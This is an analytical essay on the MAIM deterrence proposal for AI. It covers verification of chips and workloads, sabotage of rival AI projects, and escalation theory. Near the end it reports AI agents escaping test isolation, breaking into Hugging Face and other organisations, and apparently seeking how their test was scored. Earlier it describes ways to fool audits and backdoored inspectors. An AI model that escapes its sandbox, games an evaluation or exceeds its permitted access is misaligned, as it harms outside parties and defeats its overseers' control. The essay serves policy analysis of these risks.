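| Tracking chips and their locations | Where computing power is | Proposed, and easier for new chips than existing ones |
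| AI inspectors | Whether a site complies, without exposing its secrets | Proposed |

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Governments would still have to find the chips already in use, and China would have to cooperate in tracking chips from its own companies, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger. A complete register would show where the chips were, but not what they were being used for.

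One proposed workload check works like an audit. The site's owner declares which models it trained and which it ran, and gives inspectors the code and data. The inspectors rerun samples of the work on computers that both sides trust to check the reported results. They also use power readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of that total, the owner has to explain the rest.

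An owner could try to cheat, for example by declaring code designed to pass the test while hiding its real work, or by understating how efficiently its chips ran. Repeating the same computation can also give slightly different results even when nobody is cheating, so inspectors have to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues propose remedies for the difficulties they identify, but expect that determined states could get around the technical checks until much more research is done.

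Security features built into chips could eventually be the least prone to error, but each government would have to trust the supplier. China has good reason to worry that an American chip might contain a backdoor, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Devices attached to existing chips might be easier to accept, because both sides could examine them first.

AI inspectors raise the same problem of trust. Each government would need to know that the other had not trained the inspector to overlook something or to pass secrets home. Hendrycks and Khoja write that work since the MAIM paper gives an early but promising picture of how AI-assisted inspections and checks on chip location could work. This is encouraging, but they are describing measures that states could pursue, not ones already in use.

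Human inspectors could do some of the work sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work. The obstacle to physical inspection is therefore more political than technical, because a government would have to let a rival's representatives into the buildings where its most valuable AI runs.

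None of these methods is designed to recognise a recursion. A workload check might show that thousands of AI agents were writing and testing code for a new model, but not necessarily whether people were directing them. Employees would be more likely to know, which makes interviews and whistleblowers especially useful. But the more research a developer automates, the fewer employees it needs, and a project that had fully automated its research might have only a handful of people who could report it.

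## Whether sabotage would stop an AI project

A state that recognises a rival's bid for dominance in time still needs an attack that works. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to the "relative ease" of sabotaging a rival's AI project. If sabotage is harder than they suggest, a rival could accept the damage and keep building, and the threat would do little to deter it.

### Stopping, delaying and degrading

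Attacks differ in how much they take from the builder.

| Effect of the attack | What happens to the project | When it denies the builder dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The builder gives up or cannot finish | For as long as the stoppage lasts |
| Delaying | The builder finishes later | If rivals catch up in the meantime |
| Degrading | The builder ends up with a weaker model or fewer chips | If what remains gives it no large lead |

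For deterrence by denial, a delay matters only if it is long enough to change who wins. A builder six months ahead loses its whole lead if sabotage stops its work for six months while its rival continues. The same stoppage does much less once a recursion is under way. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, the builder was five years ahead after six months, and a six-month stoppage would reduce that lead only to four and a half years. Sabotage is therefore most useful before the recursion begins, when the builder has not yet crossed the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

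An attacker could also strike repeatedly. If each attack costs the builder *D* months of work, and attacks come every *T* months, the project takes roughly

1 / (1 − *D*/*T*)

times as long. Attacks that cost three months and come once a year make a project take a third longer. If they came every four months it would take four times as long, and if they came every three months it would never finish. But the attacker would have to keep succeeding against a builder that learned something from each attack.

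Mutual sabotage might not give either state an advantage. If both projects slow to half their usual speed, a leader that was six months ahead is still ahead by the same amount of progress, but the follower now needs a year to reach the leader's current level. Both governments have more time to negotiate, but neither has prevented the other from developing any capability.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state will struggle to threaten sabotage convincingly if it doubts that the sabotage would work.

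### Why AI projects look easy to disable

The largest AI data centres cannot be moved and are easy to spot. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the site during the extra years.

Weak security at AI companies gives an attacker information as well as access. A state that knows which site does the most important work can do more damage with a smaller attack and is less likely to hit a harmless site by mistake.

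The chip supply is vulnerable because a few factories serve the whole world. But an attack on those factories would leave the builder's existing chips running, so it would do little to stop recursive self-improvement that had already begun. It would hurt the builder most if the builder had just lost many chips and needed replacements. It would also hurt the attacker, unless the attacker had its own factories or a large stock of chips.

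Another advantage of quiet attacks is that the target might not notice them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers cannot reliably predict how a training run will turn out, even when nothing has gone wrong. A company with a disappointing model might therefore blame its own methods and never look for damage.

### How a project could recover

Developers are used to interruptions. Meta's training run for Llama 3 was interrupted about once every three hours, and Meta still finished the model. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so they can go back to the last good copy after a failure.

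Abecassis argues that this habit also limits sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and would probably notice interference long before the end. If they save a copy every day, they lose about a day's work when the damage is obvious, but may lose two months' work if they fail to notice it for that long. A subtle attack that stays hidden can therefore set them back further than an obvious one.

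Destroyed buildings take longer to replace, but Wildeford and Delaney note that the builder could move its training to another site while it rebuilt. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a determined government might be able to take over commercial data centres for the project.

Abecassis also doubts that one attack could reach all the hardware. Different organisations run it, the machines differ, and an operator who saw damage spreading could switch off the rest. If the time a project takes depends only on the number of chips, losing a share *x* of them makes the remaining work take 1 / (1 − *x*) times as long. Losing a tenth of the chips would add about 11 per cent to the remaining time. The attacker would have to destroy half of them to double it.

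Disabling every site in a project is hard. Suppose the builder has five equal sites, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 59 per cent chance of disabling all five. But a builder left with one site would need five times as long to finish, and might well lose the race.

A surviving fragment of a project is more dangerous if the builder has already trained the model it wants, which is another reason an early attack achieves more than a late one. The builder can keep copies of the model far from the data centre that trained it. Destroying that data centre would then deprive the builder of computing power but not the model, and it could resume the recursion wherever it found enough chips.

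In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis cites, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, covert sabotage slowed both sides' projects but halted neither. He had not yet encountered a scenario in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

The sample is small, and the damage in an exercise depends on its organisers' assumptions. The exercises are probably better evidence about what people choose to do in these roles. The players kept developing AI even though they could expect sabotage, and continued after suffering it. This is a worse sign for MAIM than the modest damage, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make builders stop.

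### Osirak, Stuxnet and Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide evidence from real conflicts. They suggest that destroying a facility is much easier than ending a programme.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq never got it working. Historians disagree about how the raid affected Iraq's wider nuclear ambitions. The raid's defenders say that it closed off a route to plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. She accepts that it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but says Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later.

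Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on the Iraqi programme, said it grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion after the raid. Former colleagues have questioned his reliability, so these numbers may be too high. Even so, the raid could have both delayed an Iraqi bomb and made Iraq try harder to get one. An attack on an AI project might do the same, particularly if the builder had been undecided about bidding for dominance.

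Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, is a closer precedent for covert sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as one. Abecassis writes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack disabled the same share of an AI developer's chips, a year-long project would take about six weeks longer, or less if the developer soon replaced the chips. Even a small amount of damage could cause a longer delay if staff lost trust in their equipment and stopped work to look for faults. But Iran kept enriching uranium, so Stuxnet at most delayed its programme.

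The strikes of June 2025 were far heavier. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan. Estimates of the damage differed widely:

| Who made the estimate | What they said |
|---|---|
| President Trump | The strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment facilities |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in an early assessment leaked to the press | A delay of months |
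| The director of the CIA | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| A Pentagon spokesman, in July | A delay of one to two years |
| The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Some enrichment possible again within months |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because rebuilding a large plant takes longer than getting a few centrifuges running. Others differ because so little information was available. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, just before the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the material. The attackers had wrecked buildings at known locations, but they then knew less about what remained.

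In late February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed the country's leader, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. If the earlier strikes had achieved lasting success, the two countries would have had one less reason to attack again only eight months later. But this war had wider aims than the nuclear programme, so it does not prove that the earlier strikes had failed.

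AI projects differ from nuclear programmes in several ways, some of which favour the attacker. A two-year delay is short for a nuclear programme, but it is four times the lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimate the United States has over China in AI. An attacker who could set an AI project back as far as the Pentagon claimed to have set back Iran's nuclear programme might therefore decide the race. AI data centres also need far more power and cooling than enrichment plants, so they would be harder to rebuild inside a mountain, where Iran had built its plant at Fordow.

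Other differences from nuclear programmes would help an AI project recover from sabotage. Its developers can keep copies of a model, which Iran could not do with enriched uranium. The United States and China can also make or buy much more of what they need than Iraq and Iran could, since those countries depended heavily on foreign suppliers. And because AI projects have paying customers, a company would have a commercial reason to rebuild its data centres even if its government had given up on dominance. An outsider could not easily tell whether the rebuilding was for profit or for dominance.

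### Data centres under attack in 2026

Armed forces also attacked data centres in two wars in 2026. None of these sites was part of a bid for dominance, but the attacks show what happens to large computing facilities in a war.

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* describes this as one of the first direct hits on a major global cloud provider during military action. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Nearly 60 AWS services went down, according to TechTarget.

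AWS divides each region into zones so that when one fails, the others can take over. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

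A few drones thus put some of the world's best-funded data centres out of action for at least six months. The effect on customers was much smaller. AWS had advised them to leave Bahrain after the first strike, and most had left before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An AI builder with spare capacity could also move its work, but this would be harder for a training project that fills a 1,000-megawatt (MW) site, because it would need another site of about that size, and very few exist.

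In response to Iranian attacks, the Emirates will probably spread a planned 5,000 MW AI campus across the country and may put parts of it underground, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

Attacks on the Russian company Yandex came closer to sabotage of an AI project. On 8 October a Ukrainian drone hit its data centre at Sasovo, which housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026). Drones disabled several modules of its Kaluga site the next day. By 11 October they had also halted a site in Vladimir, disrupting more than 80 services. These included the interface through which other companies use Yandex's language model, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex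 Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. Russia said it shot down 479 drones on the night of the Vladimir attack, but even if that figure is right, its air defences could not protect a site that Ukraine had strong reasons to target.

President Zelenskiy did not explicitly claim the attacks, but said Ukraine was answering Russian strikes on its own data centres. The Russian strikes had forced some Ukrainian sites to suspend operations, and one briefly cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

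Reports conflict on whether the strikes damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. A week after the first attack, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reported that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three. It added that cleaning them could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages. On 26 October Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the machines would train language models again "once brought back online".

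Neither account is fully reliable. The first relied on outside specialists, and Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure. If Yandex is telling the truth, the two machines at Sasovo had still probably stood idle for 18 days, because their building was unusable even though no chips were lost. That would be a real delay, though much shorter than the six-month lead in the example above. If the specialists were right, the delay could last years, mainly because Russia cannot easily buy replacements. How long a project takes to recover may depend more on its owner's access to chips than on the attack.

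Yandex's move would be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Its supercomputers do not depend on one another, according to a source cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026), so the company can set them up separately. They are also small by the standards of the leading AI companies. The Kaluga site, which Yandex has called its most powerful data centre in Russia, had a grid connection of 49 MW, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. That is about a twentieth of the power of Colossus 2, which nobody could move to another site within weeks.

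These attacks support one claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, that a state can disable a large data centre with fairly cheap weapons. They also support Abecassis, because users and equipment moved elsewhere. The attackers were already at war, so they could strike repeatedly without starting a new conflict. A state enforcing a red line in peacetime might get only one strike before its rival responded.

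### What AI adds to cyberattack and defence

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to use cyberattacks, so the threat would become stronger if AI made such attacks more effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that models are rapidly getting better at them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

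Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that included makers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. An early lead in AI may therefore help whichever side has it, whether that side is attacking or defending. In a race to superintelligence, the builder has the lead, and its rivals would have to break into its project using weaker AI than the builder was using to keep them out.

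Better cyberattacks may also help spies more than saboteurs, because spies only need to get into the network, while saboteurs must also do damage that the developer cannot quickly repair using backups and spare sites. AISI's simulation measured progress through a network, so it provides little evidence about how long a developer would take to recover.

AI could still make a difference by allowing more frequent attacks. A three-month setback once a year would make the project take a third longer, but one every four months would make it take four times as long. The builder, however, would use its own AI to shorten the setbacks. If it cut each one to a month, attacks every four months would make the project take only a third longer.

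## Whether a state would carry out the threat

A government might not dare to order sabotage even if it would work, because the owner of the damaged project could retaliate. Between nuclear powers, a dispute over a data centre could escalate into a war worse than losing the race. If the state leading the race expects its rival to hold back for this reason, it has little reason to fear the rival's threats.

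### How sabotage could be deterred

Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM. They point to the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

The text is less explicit. The administration wrote that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and the systems that control those forces or warn of an attack. A leaked draft had mentioned attacks on nuclear command systems in cyberspace, but the published version replaced that line with a more general one, according to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack*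 (2018). There was still little doubt that a cyberattack on one of the listed targets could qualify, according to Defense One (2018).

American policy is much the same today. The Biden administration's 2022 review also relied on nuclear weapons to deter "high consequence" non-nuclear attacks, while keeping what the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* calls "a very high bar" for using them. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he did not plan a formal new review and thought the first Trump administration's declared policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In August he and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would not change, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

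Whether sabotage of an AI project would qualify depends on the attack. Corrupting a training run would probably fall far below the bar if it harmed nobody. A missile strike on a data centre would be an attack on American infrastructure, though perhaps still not an extreme one. A saboteur can't tell from the policy whether an attack between these two would qualify. Oscar Delaney warns in his essay for IAPS that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack could seem graver than the attacker intended.

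Threats of nuclear retaliation also have a credibility problem. A nuclear strike would not bring back a lost model, and it could lead to the destruction of American cities. Colby makes a similar point about large nuclear options in general, arguing that political leaders might refuse to use them. He wants more limited options that a president could plausibly choose. If these made nuclear retaliation more believable, they would also make sabotaging an American project more dangerous.

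China has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has made no such pledge. If China kept its pledge, an American government that sabotaged a Chinese project would run less nuclear risk than a Chinese government that sabotaged an American one. But the United States cannot be sure that China would keep it after an attack on Chinese soil, and China could do great harm without nuclear weapons.

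Hendrycks and Khoja use the example of the power grid to defend vague red lines, but it also weakens their case. If America's nuclear threats have helped to protect the grid, they may also protect AI data centres from maiming attacks.

### How much risk of war is worth running

A rough calculation shows how a government might weigh the danger. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader's project will lead to domination, a loss it puts at 100, and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage would avert that loss. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss by 0.30 × 0.50 × 100 = 15. If war would be a loss of 150, sabotage is better than doing nothing only if it brings less than a 10 per cent chance of war, because 10 per cent of 150 is 15.

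In general, let *p* be the chance that the project leads to domination, *s* the chance that sabotage averts this, *D* the loss from domination and *W* the cost of war. Acting pays if the chance of war it brings is below

*psD* / *W*.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| | Value in the example | Highest acceptable chance of war with a lower value | Highest acceptable chance of war with a higher value |
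|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project leads to domination | 30% | 3.3% (if 10%) | 20% (if 60%) |
| Chance that sabotage averts domination | 50% | 4% (if 20%) | 16% (if 80%) |
| Loss from domination | 100 | 5% (if 50) | 20% (if 200) |
| Cost of war | 150 | 15% (if 100) | 1% (if 1,500) |

Uncertainty about several numbers compounds. If the first three were all half as large, the rival could accept only a 1.25 per cent chance of war. If instead the loss from domination and the chance of it were both twice as large, it could accept 40 per cent. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, similarly calls the calculation behind MAIM volatile because the stakes are immense and uncertain. The leader has to guess which numbers its rival is using, and may easily guess wrong.

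How bad a war would be is especially hard to estimate, because it could be anything from a brief exchange of missiles to a nuclear war that destroyed both countries. People in the same country may also disagree about how war compares with domination. Rulers who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, under foreign domination might think it almost as bad as nuclear war, though most of their citizens probably would not. A threat of sabotage would therefore be more believable from a government that put its own survival first than from one that answered to its voters.

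War could also break out if the rival refrains from sabotage, so only the risk that sabotage adds matters to the calculation. If the rival already expected a 20 per cent chance of war without sabotage, it could accept a chance of up to 30 per cent with sabotage. A rival therefore has less reason to hold back if it expects war anyway.

The risk of war also depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a rival values averting domination at 30 units and avoiding war at 150. A covert cyberattack with a 10 per cent chance of averting domination and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing war has an expected benefit of 3 and an expected loss of 0.75. Missile strikes with a 60 per cent chance of averting domination and a 20 per cent chance of causing war have an expected benefit of 18 and an expected loss of 30. This rival would order the cyberattack but not the missile strikes, so its threat is believable only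 for less escalatory attacks, which do the project less harm.

Mazarr thinks the heavier threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might need to hit only the few very large sites that matter most, but that would still carry much of the risk of war and would leave the leading state with places to rebuild.

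Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger when applied to cyberattacks. They point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when little is at stake, so a government would probably have an attack ready. A political leader would still have to approve its use, knowing that the target might respond.

For the case in which the United States leads, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 per cent that all three would happen.

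The estimate is one analyst's judgement, and its three probabilities depend on one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. His second figure covers only successful sabotage, so the chance that China would at least try is higher. He adds that attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

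### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat could work even if nobody would carry it out deliberately. He called it a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because the war would ruin it too. But it can do something that makes war a little more likely, through an accident, a panic or a commander's mistake.

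Schelling later compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can keep moving closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, until the other gives in.

The side with less at stake gives in first. Suppose again that the leader's project has a 30 per cent chance of achieving domination and that each side would lose 150 in a war. The leader would gain 50 from domination, and the rival would lose 100. Continuing is then worth 15 to the leader, which should stop once the risk of war passes 10 per cent. Making the leader stop is worth 30 to the rival, so the rival can accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. The leader therefore gives in first, even if sabotage has done its project no harm.

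The best argument for threats of sabotage between nuclear powers is that a state probably fears being dominated more than it wants to dominate. Delaney similarly argues that the American public does not see dominance as a priority but would very much want to avoid a nuclear war. However, if the leading state thinks that stopping would let its rival dominate, it has as much at stake as the rival. Wildeford and Delaney add that political opponents could portray a concession as giving in to blackmail.

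Climbing an escalation ladder creates some of the risk that Schelling had in mind. Bombing a data centre would raise the danger of a wider war whatever the attacker intended. Covert sabotage raises that danger much less, because a target that has not noticed an attack has no reason to feel endangered. Open cyberattacks are so common that one more would reveal little about whether the attacker would ever use missiles. Delaney argues that a state could show it was serious by escalating gradually. This is plausible once the state does something it would not normally do.

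Schelling's idea also conflicts with the safeguards in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on the escalation ladder in advance, which would make accidental war less likely. But it would also remove much of the danger that makes a small attack frightening, so the leader would have less reason to stop and the rival would have to rely on the damage the attack does to the project.

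Escalating step by step can mislead the attacker too. Suppose the attacker would accept a 10 per cent risk of war for the whole campaign, and each of four steps carries a 3 per cent risk. Each step looks acceptable, but the four together carry a risk of about 11.5 per cent. A government that approved each attack separately could therefore run a risk it would have rejected at the start.

Once the attacks begin, the rival goes beyond deterrence and tries to make the leader abandon something already under way, which Schelling called compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, because a government that stops after an attack backs down in public and cannot claim, as a deterred government can, that it never meant to start.

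Threats also have to come with assurances, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes in summarising Schelling. The leader needs to believe that if it stops, the sabotage will end and the rival will not race ahead in the meantime. Delaney expects China would provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, and would do better to offer limits on both countries' projects.

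### The strike that the United States did not make

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China was developing its first atomic bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes the debate using declassified records. President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and his officials considered air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 the American negotiator Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested.

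Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would not alter the balance of power enough to justify an attack that risked serious political damage or carried high military risks. An attack might also only delay the programme, and American officials could not be sure they had found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, but left open the possibility of hitting the sites if war broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

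Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered action against the Chinese nuclear programme. It held back, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and its alliance with the Soviet Union had largely collapsed. This is awkward for their argument, because a state threatening a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would have far more to fear.

But the gain from attacking was also much smaller in 1964. A few Chinese bombs could not have given China dominance over the United States. If American officials had put the chance of Chinese dominance at 1 per cent and used the other numbers in the example, a war risk of one in 300 would have been too high. A government that believed a rival was close to a strategic monopoly would accept a much higher risk. The episode therefore suggests that officials must believe a new capability would be decisive before they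 will attack, and that disliking or fearing it isn't enough.

It is uncertain whether Chinese officials would see enough danger in an American superintelligence project to risk a war over it. According to Liang, Colby said in August 2026 that nobody will be able to "absolutely dominate" because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Colby was discussing nuclear strategy rather than AI, but if Chinese officials take the same view of superintelligence, they may consider the danger too small to justify that risk.

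### Who would be the aggressor?

A government is more likely to carry out a threat it can defend to its allies and its public. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that threats to sabotage AI development are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a bid for dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power.

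A threat of sabotage is coercive, as deterrent threats generally are, but it can also be self-defence. The self-defence argument is convincing if the leader intends to dominate others. It is weaker against a company that crosses the proposed red line by automating its research only to make cheaper products.

The danger of losing control of AI is a better moral argument for sabotage in that case. A developer that risks everyone's lives does wrong even if it means well, and the people it endangers have not agreed to the risk. But the argument applies equally to a state's own companies and those of its allies, so a government that used it only against its rival would seem to want to win the race.

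International law offers less support for sabotage. The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or with the Security Council's permission. Building a powerful AI is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless the state has accepted a limit. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states could consider the pursuit of dominance an act of war is therefore a political argument with little basis in existing law.

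Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An AI project that might produce a decisive weapon in a year would not meet this test.

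Some lawyers favour a looser version, under which a state may act when it has one last chance to defend itself. This fits the fear behind MAIM better, since a rival may be unable to act once the leader has superintelligence. But these lawyers generally also require that the adversary has committed itself to attacking, which a saboteur would struggle to prove about a research project. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

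In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. On this view, publicly promising to bomb a rival's data centres would probably be unlawful even if the bombing never happened. A covert cyberattack that did no physical damage might not count as force, although the victim could still object that the attack violated its sovereignty.

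These rules would probably not restrain a government that feared for its survival. They would make severe sabotage harder and riskier, because allies might refuse to help and the victim could claim a right to respond with force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney stress how far norms would have to move. Governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous.

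### Blaming the wrong state

A saboteur can reduce its own risk by hiding. If only an identified attacker risks war, and the rival in the example has a 50 per cent chance of staying unidentified, it could accept a 20 per cent chance of war once identified, rather than 10 per cent. Secrecy therefore makes a threat of sabotage easier to carry out, but it may shift some of the danger to a state that did nothing.

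Advanced AI could make this more common if, as Wildeford and Delaney expect, it helps attackers imitate other states. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has less hope of competing in AI. If Russia damaged an American data centre and left Chinese-looking traces, the United States might retaliate against China. China would then risk war even though it had sabotaged nothing, so it would have less reason to hold back.

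The attacker may also be a company's AI, acting without any government's knowledge. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents took part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another while OpenAI tested their cyber abilities, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

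Other cases came to light soon afterwards. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

These incidents didn't cause an international crisis, but a similar attack on a Chinese AI laboratory would be much more dangerous. Chinese officials would see hundreds of coordinated American agents breaking into their AI infrastructure, which might look like a cyberattack from the ladder's lower rungs. For the first week, even the responsible company might be unable to explain it. The US government could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but it would also deny a covert operation, so Chinese officials might not believe it.

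Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* applies Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance to the AI race, in which AI agents have already attacked other systems on their own. Such accidents add to the danger of war, but they make a poor threat because the target cannot stop the agents by conceding, and the government that appears to be threatening may not know that they are loose.

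The US–China incident channel could help if the American government had convincing evidence to send. A company would have to notice quickly that its agents had escaped, tell the government, and hand over records showing what instructions the agents had received. Some of those records would reveal how the company trains and tests its most advanced models, so the government might have to choose between protecting these secrets and persuading China that the attack was an accident.

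## Whether the standoff would last

The standoff would last only if each government kept believing, through crises and years of technical change, that the other could disable its AI project and would dare to. Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. A standoff has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first, even when both think a conflict is near. It has arms-race stability if neither side gains by gradually making itself less vulnerable. Submarines gave the Cold War standoff crisis stability because neither side could find and destroy them all in a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 supported arms-race stability by limiting defences against missiles.

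### The temptation to strike first

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has an advantage in a crisis because a government cannot make its own project safe just by attacking first. A rival whose project has been disabled can still sabotage the attacker's. If neither project changed much, a standoff between two hostile governments could last for years.

The danger grows when a target becomes harder to hit. A government that suspects its rival can attack now or wait for better evidence. Waiting may save it from attacking a harmless project, but it may also lose its best chance to stop a dangerous one. Let *p* be the chance that the project leads to domination, *D* the loss from domination, and *K* the expected cost of attacking, which comes mainly from the risk of war. An attack now would avert domination with probability *s*₁, and a later attack with probability *s*₂. If waiting would reveal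 the truth, and a later attack would still be worthwhile, the government does better to attack now when

*p*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)*D* > (1 − *p*)*K*.

The left side is the protection lost by waiting, and the right side is the expected cost of attacking a harmless project.

In the earlier example, the project has a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of averting it, and domination would mean a loss of 100 and war a loss of 150. If an attack carries an 8 per cent risk of war, *K* is 12 and attacking now is worth 3. Waiting is worth 11.4 if the target stays as easy to hit. But if the government expects a later attack to have less than a 22 per cent chance of success, it should attack now, even though the project is no more likely to be dangerous than before.

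Rivals have a reason to attack quickly while a project's protection is being built, but not if the project has always been well protected. A state that wanted to protect its project would therefore do best to finish before anyone thought the project was close to superintelligence. Progress in AI can also end a rival's chance to attack. Mazarr points out that a state able to reach superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

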